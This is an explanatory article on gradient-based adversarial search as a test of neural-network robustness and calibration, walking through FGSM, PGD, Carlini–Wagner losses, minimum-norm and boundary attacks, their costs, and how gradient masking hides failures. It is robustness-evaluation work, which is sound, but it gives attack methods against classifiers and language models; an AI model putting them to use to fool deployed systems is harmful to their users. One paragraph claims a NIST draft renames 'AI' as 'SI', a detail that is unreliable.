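# Gradient-based search as a test of model robustness and calibration

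## What is gradient-based search, and what is it meant to test?

Gradient-based search tests a neural network by looking for inputs on which it fails. The tester usually starts with an input that the network handles correctly, calculates how each part of the input would have to change for the network to do worse, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats. Two research groups, one working on malware detection and the other on image recognition, introduced the method in 2013, and evaluators have since applied it to language models. The failing inputs it finds often differ very little from ordinary ones, but adding random noise to ordinary inputs rarely produces them.

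An image classifier, for example, takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier f returns a probability for every label on a fixed list ("cat", "truck" and so on). A loss function L compares that output with the correct label y and produces a single number, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1%.

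Gradient-based search uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the input instead of the network's weights. During training, the developer computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. During a search, the tester keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. These slopes, one per input value, make up the input gradient. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. For a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the tester has to recompute it after each move.

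### The search problem

Without some limit the task would be trivial, since anyone can turn a cat into a truck by swapping the photograph. The tester therefore fixes in advance which changes count. Writing d for the change and ε (epsilon) for the largest size it may have, the problem is

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

The goal is to find the change no larger than ε that makes the loss as high as possible. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change.

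A figure for ε is meaningful only when the norm is stated. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Colour values in a digital picture normally run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 of the original steps, about 3% of the range. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, all 150,528 values may move at once, and a person will hardly notice. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay nearly still. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much. If every value in the 224 by 224 picture moves by the full 8/255, the change measures 0.03 in ℓ∞ and about 12 in ℓ2.

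The budget and norm are part of what security researchers call a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a methodological guide by several of the field's main contributors, that every evaluation should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. Someone disguising malware, for example, need not keep the change small as long as the program still does its harm. But they argue that a model that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Resisting those tiny changes does not guarantee that a model will withstand realistic attacks.

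The formula also uses the loss as a surrogate objective for what the tester wants to measure, which is whether the model predicts the wrong label. That outcome is yes or no, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow, whereas the loss has a useful slope. A higher loss usually goes with a wrong label, but a search can raise the loss considerably while the model still ranks the correct label first.

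Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that produces an error. This gives a distance for each input, which they average over a test set, whereas the fixed-budget version gives a success or a failure.

### Where the method came from

Attempts to fool classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace evasion of linear spam filters to work from 2004. They credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to use gradients to attack both linear models and neural networks.

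One of those groups, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), came from computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, studied detectors that give each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. Their algorithm changes a malicious sample in steps to lower its score. If a step takes the sample further from the original than allowed, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. They lowered the score as far as they could because a defender could catch a sample just below zero by shifting the threshold slightly. They simulated one attacker who knows the detector completely and another who knows only its type and the features it uses, and so must train a substitute on similar data. They demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, then tested it on malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot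 feasibly remove it. They found the detectors easy to evade.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common assumption that image networks behave smoothly around the pictures they classify correctly. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and every sample they studied, they found such a change that was hard to see. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

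A tester who used only random noise would have judged some networks that read handwritten digits to be robust, even though gradient-based search made them fail. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changes found by the search, averaging 0.058 per pixel, brought one small network to an error rate of 100%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, 51% of answers were correct.

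### Access and terminology

To compute an input gradient exactly, the tester needs white-box access, which means having the model's weights and gradients. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include the training data and any defences, and add a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. They acknowledge that full knowledge is a very strong assumption. Testers make it to learn how a system holds up against the worst adversary it could face. Carlini and colleagues support the same assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design except the key is public.

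NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a deployed model. This covers modifications of any size, however they were found. Research papers generally use the term more narrowly, for a slight modification produced by a search. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions through software. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. NIST describes the draft's terminology as consistent with the research literature. Comments close on 18 December, and the 2025 definitions remain the settled ones until a final version appears.

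### What a found failure proves

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and a search within the budget then finds changes that make it mislabel 400 of those 940. The attack success rate, which is the share of cases where this search finds a failure at this budget, is 400 out of 940, or 43%. Some researchers also count the 60 pictures that were mislabeled from the start, so the denominator is worth checking. The search found no such change for the other 540 pictures, so a paper would typically report a robust accuracy of 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

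Robust accuracy, though, is the share of pictures that stay correct under every allowed change, and the search tried only some of them, so the true figure is at most 54%. If a better search next year breaks 500 of the 540 survivors, the estimate will drop to 4% even though the model hasn't changed. When an evaluator runs several searches, a picture counts as a survivor only if it withstood all of them. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reaches the corresponding result for language models that return a verdict. The attack success rate measures vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, so under the thesis's assumptions, one minus that rate is only an upper bound on robustness.

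A failure found by the search is therefore much stronger evidence than a search that finds none. A found failure shows that the model fails on that input, as long as the change is within the stated budget and the original label is still correct. Anyone can confirm the model's error by running it once. To keep the label correct, testers prefer changes too small to make a picture of a cat look like anything else. When a search finds no failure, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have stopped early or moved in the wrong direction. Biggio and colleagues already warned that their gradient descent could stop in a flat region while the malicious file was still classified as malicious.

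Testing every possible change is infeasible. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, and the number of combinations for the 224-by-224 picture has more than 185,000 digits. A certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that covers every combination, would be enough, but certificates are hard to obtain for large networks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim that no attack works, and testing can support that claim only with a record of serious attempts that failed.

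### Confidence as a second target

A model can also fail by being overconfident or underconfident. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, if a model is calibrated, a label should be correct in 30% of the cases where the model gives it probability 0.3 (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). Most studies check only the model's top answer and use that answer's probability as the confidence.

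The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N predictions into B groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Take 1,000 predictions in two bins. In one, 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, a gap of 0.05. In the other, 400 predictions average 0.70 and 60% are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. The weights stop a nearly empty bin from counting as much as a full one, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Where a single badly calibrated region could do damage, evaluators may prefer the maximum calibration error, the largest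 gap in any bin, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends considering for high-risk uses. The number depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers inside one bin can cancel.

Unlike a lack of robustness, poor calibration can't be shown directly by finding failures. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence is compatible with perfect calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model gets one in a hundred such answers wrong. Calibration depends on the distribution of inputs, and a search that selects inputs because the model gets them wrong creates a new distribution. The ECE can be very high on those inputs and very low on ordinary ones, and both measurements can be accurate.

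### Three reasons for running the test

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three common motives for measuring robustness, and what counts as good evidence depends on which of them applies.

Someone defending a deployed system needs to know what attackers can do and what they are likely to try. A spam filter whose weights are secret therefore needs a different evaluation from a published model. If the filter withstands a strong white-box search, which uses the weights, that is reassuring because a black-box attacker has less information. A failure is harder to interpret, since real attackers may never look for the weakness it reveals. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that flagged 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any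 optimisation.

The concern in worst-case safety is that a bad input will eventually occur by chance, without an attacker, and random testing is poor at ruling this out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. A search that looks for failures can distinguish such a system from one that never fails. For this purpose, the allowed changes have to cover the variation the system will meet in use, such as lighting or sensor noise for a car's camera, and testers who can see the weights should use them. Finding a failure doesn't show how often it would occur in use, and for a safety case that frequency may matter as much as the failure.

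The remaining motive is scientific. Networks match or exceed human accuracy on many image tasks, yet small changes found by search can reduce their accuracy to random guessing, far below any human's. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and networks make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and so treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Testing whether they differ in this way requires showing people the same altered pictures under comparable conditions. The difference may be less clear than it looks, since Carlini and colleagues note in the same guide that people who see a picture only briefly also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

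## Why is following the gradient a quick way to find failures?

Following the gradient is quick because one calculation, which takes about as much compute as running the network twice, gives the slope for every input value, however many there are. It is also quick because, when an input has thousands of values, a small change along those slopes moves the network's output much further than a random change of the same size.

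### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to measure a slope is to change one input value slightly, run the network again and see how much the loss changes. This method, called finite differences, takes one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for the unchanged input and one more for each value. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 values, so it needs 3,073 passes. The result is also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, explains that a very small change increases rounding error, while a larger one makes the approximation worse.

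Estimating the gradient from repeated runs of the model is impractical for larger pictures. *ZOO* (2017), a study of attacks that use only a model's outputs, considers a network that takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. With two runs per input value, which gives a better estimate than one, a single gradient requires 536,406 runs. At ten milliseconds a run, each step of the search takes about an hour and a half.

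Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train neural networks, computes all the slopes at once by working backwards from the output. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) illustrates it with the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores ln 2, 2 × 5 and sin 5, then combines them into y = 11.652. The backward pass then applies the chain rule to each operation in reverse, starting from y. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and through the product, with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, with slope 2, and through the sine, with slope −cos 5 (about −0.28), so its total slope is about 1.72. One backward pass produces both slopes, and one would also be enough for a function with 3,072 inputs.

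By the cheap gradient principle, if a program computes a single number in elementary steps, computing its whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the work of running the program, and the constant does not depend on the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe, who published it in 1982. For arithmetic circuits, the result is known as the Baur-Strassen theorem, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024).

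Estimates of the constant vary. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says it is guaranteed to be at most 6 and is typically 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is commonly 4 to 5. The 2015 survey also reports a timing test on a physics function with 50 variables, in which backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function itself and finite differences took 28.6 times as long.

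For a neural network, the constant is easy to work out because nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication by weights. In training, each layer's backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input and another for its weights, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) calculates. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, a note on counting arithmetic operations, gives the same ratio for deep image networks, with a range from 1 to 3 depending on the design. A search doesn't change the weights, so it can skip their gradients. The forward and backward passes together then take about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, or about three if the software computes the weight gradients anyway.

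Backpropagation's speed depends on having a single output number. Finding the slopes of all ten of a classifier's label scores would take ten backward passes, which is one reason to express the goal of the search as one loss. Backpropagation also uses more memory than a forward pass alone, because the backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results. Programmers can save memory by storing only some of those results and recomputing the rest.

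### The best single step

Suppose the tester has the gradient g, with one slope gᵢ for each input value. For a small change d, the loss is approximately its current value plus the sum of each slope times the change in that value:

$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each dᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The tester can therefore maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is dᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In both cases the term equals ε times the size of gᵢ, and no allowed change can make it larger. The best step is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient:

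$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

If the loss has slopes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02 with respect to three input values, the step changes those values by +ε, −ε and +ε, and the loss rises by about 0.52ε. The third value moves as far as the first, even though it affects the loss much less, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each value's change separately. An ℓ2 budget is shared among all the values, so the best step under it is proportional to the gradient.

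*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits got 89.4% of the pictures wrong when they were altered with the same budget, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

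### Why the direction matters so much

A linear classifier shows how much of this success comes from the direction. Suppose it takes a picture with 3,072 values, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.05 or -0.05, and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "cat". The picture shows a cat and has a score of 3, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

A step against the gradient lowers every term of the sum at once. Each of the 3,072 changes lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.0314, or 0.00157, for a total of 4.8. The score falls from 3 to −1.8, and the label changes. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of "cat" drops from 95% to 14%.

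If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by the same 0.0314, about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.00157 times the square root of 3,072, which is 0.087. A typical random change therefore leaves the probability of "cat" between about 94.8% and 95.6%.

| Change of 8/255 to every value | Effect on the score | Score afterwards, from 3 |
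|---|---|---|
| Signs chosen by the gradient | −4.8 | −1.8 |
| Random signs, one standard deviation | ±0.087 | 2.91 to 3.09 |

To overcome a margin of 3, a random change would have to land more than 34 standard deviations from its average. At least 81% of its 3,072 signs would have to match the gradient's, when about 50% match by chance. The probability of that is less than one in 10²⁵⁸, so repeating the random test a billion times would not help. Larger noise doesn't solve the problem either. To move the score by 3 at one standard deviation, random signs would have to change each value by 1.08, more than the whole range from black to white. The gradient step has to change each value by only about 5/255. It also still works with up to 18% of the signs wrong.

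The gradient's effect, 4.8, is about 55 times the random effect, 0.087, and this ratio is about the square root of 3,072. Aligned contributions add up in proportion to the number of values n, while random ones add up in proportion to √n, so the gradient's advantage grows as √n. For the 224-by-224 colour picture from the previous section, the ratio would be 388. These figures assume weights of equal size. If the weights followed a bell curve, the ratio for 3,072 values would be about 44.

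Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why adversarial examples exist. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many input values there are, but its effect on a linear score grows in proportion to their number. A classifier with enough inputs can therefore be easy to fool even if every weight is small. The argument also fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise failed to expose the weakness of the digit-reading networks they tested.

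### How far the linear picture holds

Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their components are close to linear. A common component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers favour near-linear components because they make networks easier to train, but that their near-linearity also makes networks vulnerable to linear attacks.

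Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how a network's raw score for the target label changes along a straight line from an original picture to an adversarial example. Across 1,000 test pictures from each of two datasets, the score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. A network built from rectified linear units is made of linear pieces, and the researchers computed exactly which pieces a line through the input crosses. The original picture and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, but they would lie on the same one if the linear explanation were literally true. The FGSM direction also crossed significantly more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption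 behind the linear explanation. The evidence is still compatible with the earlier result, because a path made of many short segments with slight bends can be nearly straight overall, which matters more for a search.

Curvature matters more as the budget ε grows. When the loss is smooth, the rise that the slope predicts is proportional to ε, while the correction for curvature is roughly proportional to ε². Doubling the budget therefore doubles the predicted rise but roughly quadruples the correction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observed this on image networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For small budgets, the loss was often linear enough that one step found nearly the same examples as a longer search. As the budget grew, the best changes were less related to the gradient at the original picture, and some pointed partly against it.

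A single step also often fails when the tester wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ImageNet classifier, which chooses among 1,000 labels, using FGSM with whatever ε worked best. FGSM caused the classifier to mislabel every picture. When they chose a random wrong label as the target, FGSM succeeded on 2% of pictures, while a version with many small steps succeeded on 99%.

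### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by recomputing the gradient as it goes. (The name comes from the convention of minimising a function. Here the tester maximises the loss, so the search climbs.) Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
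3. If any value has moved more than ε from the original, return it to the limit. If any value has left the range from 0 to 1, return it to the range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then restart from another random point. One failure from any start is enough.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

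With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 0.500 may move between 0.469 and 0.531. Suppose it starts at 0.520 and its slope is positive. The first step takes it to 0.528, the second would take it to 0.536, and the projection returns it to 0.531. If changes in other values then make the slope negative, the next step lowers the value. FGSM can't make that correction because it fixes every sign at the start.

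The steps should add up to more than the budget, so that the search can cross the allowed region and turn back. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 colour levels, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and tested with 20. Later methods usually shrink the step as the search proceeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

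One step is often enough to break an ordinary network. FGSM cut the accuracy of a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained in the normal way from 99.2% to 6.4%. The extra steps matter more for networks that have had adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained digit classifier had an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered pictures, and stronger searches gradually brought it down:

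| Search | Gradients computed per picture | Accuracy under the search |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 6 percentage points. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

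Some training methods make the gap almost total. To save time, developers often use single-step examples for adversarial training, and the network can then learn to resist FGSM alone. *SORA* (2026) reports that robustness against PGD can suddenly fall to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while robustness against FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it is more likely at larger budgets. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that it can appear at a budget of 7 colour steps in networks trained from scratch, but that it became a problem at 16 when an already trained network was fully fine-tuned. Some of the remedies listed in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) encourage the loss to stay close to linear around each training picture, which is the condition under which one step is accurate.

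Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The searches ended at many different peaks of the loss, as far apart as random points would be, but the peaks had very similar heights. A local search therefore works even on such an irregular function, because it does about equally well whichever peak it reaches, and a handful of restarts is usually enough. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, although they accepted that isolated ones might exist.

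### A loss that keeps its slope

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, can leave the search without a direction when the network is very confident. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is that label's probability minus 1, and for every other label it is the label's own probability. If the correct label's logit is 20 higher than each of nine others, the slopes for those nine are each about two billionths. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so they can still work with tiny slopes, but when the gap is larger the computer rounds the slopes to exactly zero and the search stops moving.

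Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. The gradient vanished for almost every input value, and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a positive constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate, even though it never changes which label comes first. The vanishing gradient was a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for search although failures exist nearby.

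Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax altogether. In the version for any wrong label, their loss is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct one:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') - Z_y(x')$$

This loss is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong label, so it tracks misclassification more closely than cross-entropy does. Because logits change almost linearly, its slope is about as useful when the correct label leads by 20 as when it leads by 2. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling of the logits could still hide its gradient. The loss may also bring no gain where cross-entropy doesn't saturate. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, a slightly weaker attack than 20 steps with cross-entropy, which reduced it to 45.8%.

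### Searching for the nearest failure

Carlini and Wagner designed their loss for finding the smallest change that causes an error. Their search minimises

$$\|d\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+d)$$

where h is the amount by which the correct label still leads, or zero once the network is wrong. (Their own version aims at a chosen wrong label and measures how far that label trails.) The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small, the search never leaves the original picture. If it is too large, the search rushes to an error and pays little attention to distance. They therefore tried 20 values of c by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

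The choice of loss matters because c stays fixed during each run. In the experiments, the average slope of a loss based on probabilities was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest failure, a factor of about 500,000, so no single c can suit both ends of that path. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference. Three other probability-based losses found a failure in only 44% to 55% of cases.

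Later methods reach similar results with less tuning. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack, which doesn't use c and adjusts the budget ε at every step. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), ε shrinks by a small percentage if the current input already fools the network and grows by the same percentage if it doesn't. The search therefore settles around the boundary between right and wrong answers.

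In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues start from a picture that the network already labels differently from the original. They find the boundary between the two pictures and follow it towards the original. Slopes are more likely to be informative near the boundary than where the network is certain. Their ℓ2 attack needed about 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final result, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often needed several hundred.

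The results of Brendel and colleagues also test the conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient-based method. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the two attacks were nearly equal at a budget of 0.03, with an accuracy of 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under the new boundary attack. The conjecture failed on the digit network, where accuracy at a budget of 0.33 was 60.1% under PGD but 49.1% under the boundary attack, even though Brendel and colleagues had tuned the settings of both.

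If a minimum-distance search returns a distance for every picture, a single run can estimate robust accuracy at any budget ε as the share of pictures with a distance above ε. As with a fixed-budget search, these estimates are upper bounds, because a closer failure may exist. Cinà and colleagues found that a good fixed-budget attack can also estimate these distances if the tester repeats it at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds.

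### What a whole search costs

Counting a backward pass as one forward pass, the costs per picture compare as follows:

| Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 |
| Search of 1,000 steps, the usual ceiling in *AttackBench* | 2,000 |
| One finite-difference gradient, 3,072 values | 3,073 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 4,000 |
| Original Carlini–Wagner search, 20 × 10,000 steps | 400,000 |
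| One finite-difference gradient, 299-by-299 colour picture | 536,406 |

A 1,000-step search on a small picture thus takes less computation than estimating a single gradient by finite differences. For the larger picture, estimating one gradient this way takes more computation than the entire original Carlini–Wagner search. Much of that search was a precaution, since its optimiser usually came close to its best result within the first 1,000 steps of each 10,000-step run. Even with the extra steps, Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that no attack took more than a few minutes per input.

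Attacks that use more computation get better results, up to a point. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how closely it matches the best result from all the attacks combined, across all perturbation sizes (ε). Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% with about 60 passes per picture, most of them used to try different values of ε. The best attack, a PGD variant that adapts its step size and targets several wrong labels in turn, scored 97.6%.

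Measuring ordinary accuracy on a test set of 10,000 pictures takes 10,000 forward passes. A 20-step search on each picture takes the equivalent of 400,000, and 100 steps from each of 20 starting points takes the equivalent of 40 million. The actual totals are usually lower, because the tester can stop working on a picture as soon as the search finds a failure. Most of the computation then goes to pictures on which the search finds none.

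## Why does the search sometimes miss failures that exist?

A gradient-based search follows the slope of the loss, so it can miss a failure when the slope leads elsewhere. On ordinary networks this happens less often than the irregular shape of the loss would suggest. It happens more often on networks with added defences, and many of those that independent researchers re-tested were far weaker than their developers had reported.

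### The case for trusting PGD

The best argument for trusting the search is the experiment described in the previous section. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and kept reaching local maxima with similar loss. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps.

Madry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as good as any first-order method, that is, any method that uses only the gradient of the loss. They compared the idea to cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has limited computing power. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues later clearly outperformed PGD on their digit network, but the conjecture has held up well on their CIFAR-10 network. Three years after that network's release, Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, a combination of four searches, and measured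 an accuracy of 44.0%, three percentage points below the earlier figure for PGD.

Agreement among restarts is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because all 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same network's gradients. A flaw in either could make every run fail in the same way. On a model whose gradient is zero everywhere, for example, each run would end where it began, and the results would agree almost perfectly. The experiments also covered only two datasets of small images, and only networks without components that might disturb the gradient.

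The conjecture also doesn't cover methods that don't use gradients. Croce and Hein tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues with Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. It cut accuracy to 88.6%, while the three gradient-based searches they also ran left accuracy at about 90.6% or higher.

### A classifier that gives only its answer

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains gradient masking with a thought experiment. An image classifier usually returns probabilities, such as 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts these probabilities slightly, which gives a search a direction to follow. Suppose the developer makes the classifier return only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the picture almost never alters that output, so the gradient is zero. PGD would stay at its starting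 point, and the tester would record that the search found no failure for that picture.

Yet the developer hasn't corrected any errors. The classifier still mistakes all the same altered pictures for cats. An attacker can find those pictures without the missing gradient by training a second, smooth model to reproduce the first one's outputs, running the search on the second model, and trying the results on the original. According to OpenAI, the original very often misclassifies them too.

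Masking can also happen unintentionally. OpenAI warned in February 2017 that adversarial training could flatten a network's gradients. Pictures altered to fool one model often fooled an adversarially trained model too, even when a direct search on that model failed. A few months later, Mądry and colleagues proposed adversarial training on PGD examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that this method does not have the problem. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, among the methods that can still mask gradients under some settings.

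Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it is caused by how a developer built the defence. They describe three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

### Steps that block the gradient

Shattered gradients arise when a model contains an operation whose slope is missing or wrong, and the simplest example is rounding. Suppose the linear cat classifier from the previous section, whose 3,072 weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, now rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before computing its score. Each rounded value stays constant until it jumps to the next tenth, so the input gradient is zero between jumps.

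The rounding does not make the classifier safer. If the tester ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, the search moves each value by 0.0314 in the same direction as before. Assuming the values are evenly spread, about 31% of them cross a rounding threshold and jump by 0.1, so the average change after rounding is still 0.0314. A score of 3 still falls by about 4.8, to −1.8.

Athalye and colleagues call this remedy backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real model, including the rounding. On the backward pass, the tester replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one that behaves similarly, or can leave it out if it changes the picture only slightly. The resulting gradient is a little inaccurate, so the search often needs more iterations. In their tests, replacing the step on both passes worked far worse or not at all.

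Some developers shatter gradients deliberately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which numbers are kept, making the output jump. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested the defence, one of their gradient-based searches found no failures, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

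Engineers often round the numbers inside a network, storing them at low precision so that the network fits on a small device. As a side effect, this can make the search miss failures. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy rounding alone can make a network look resistant to gradient-based attacks.

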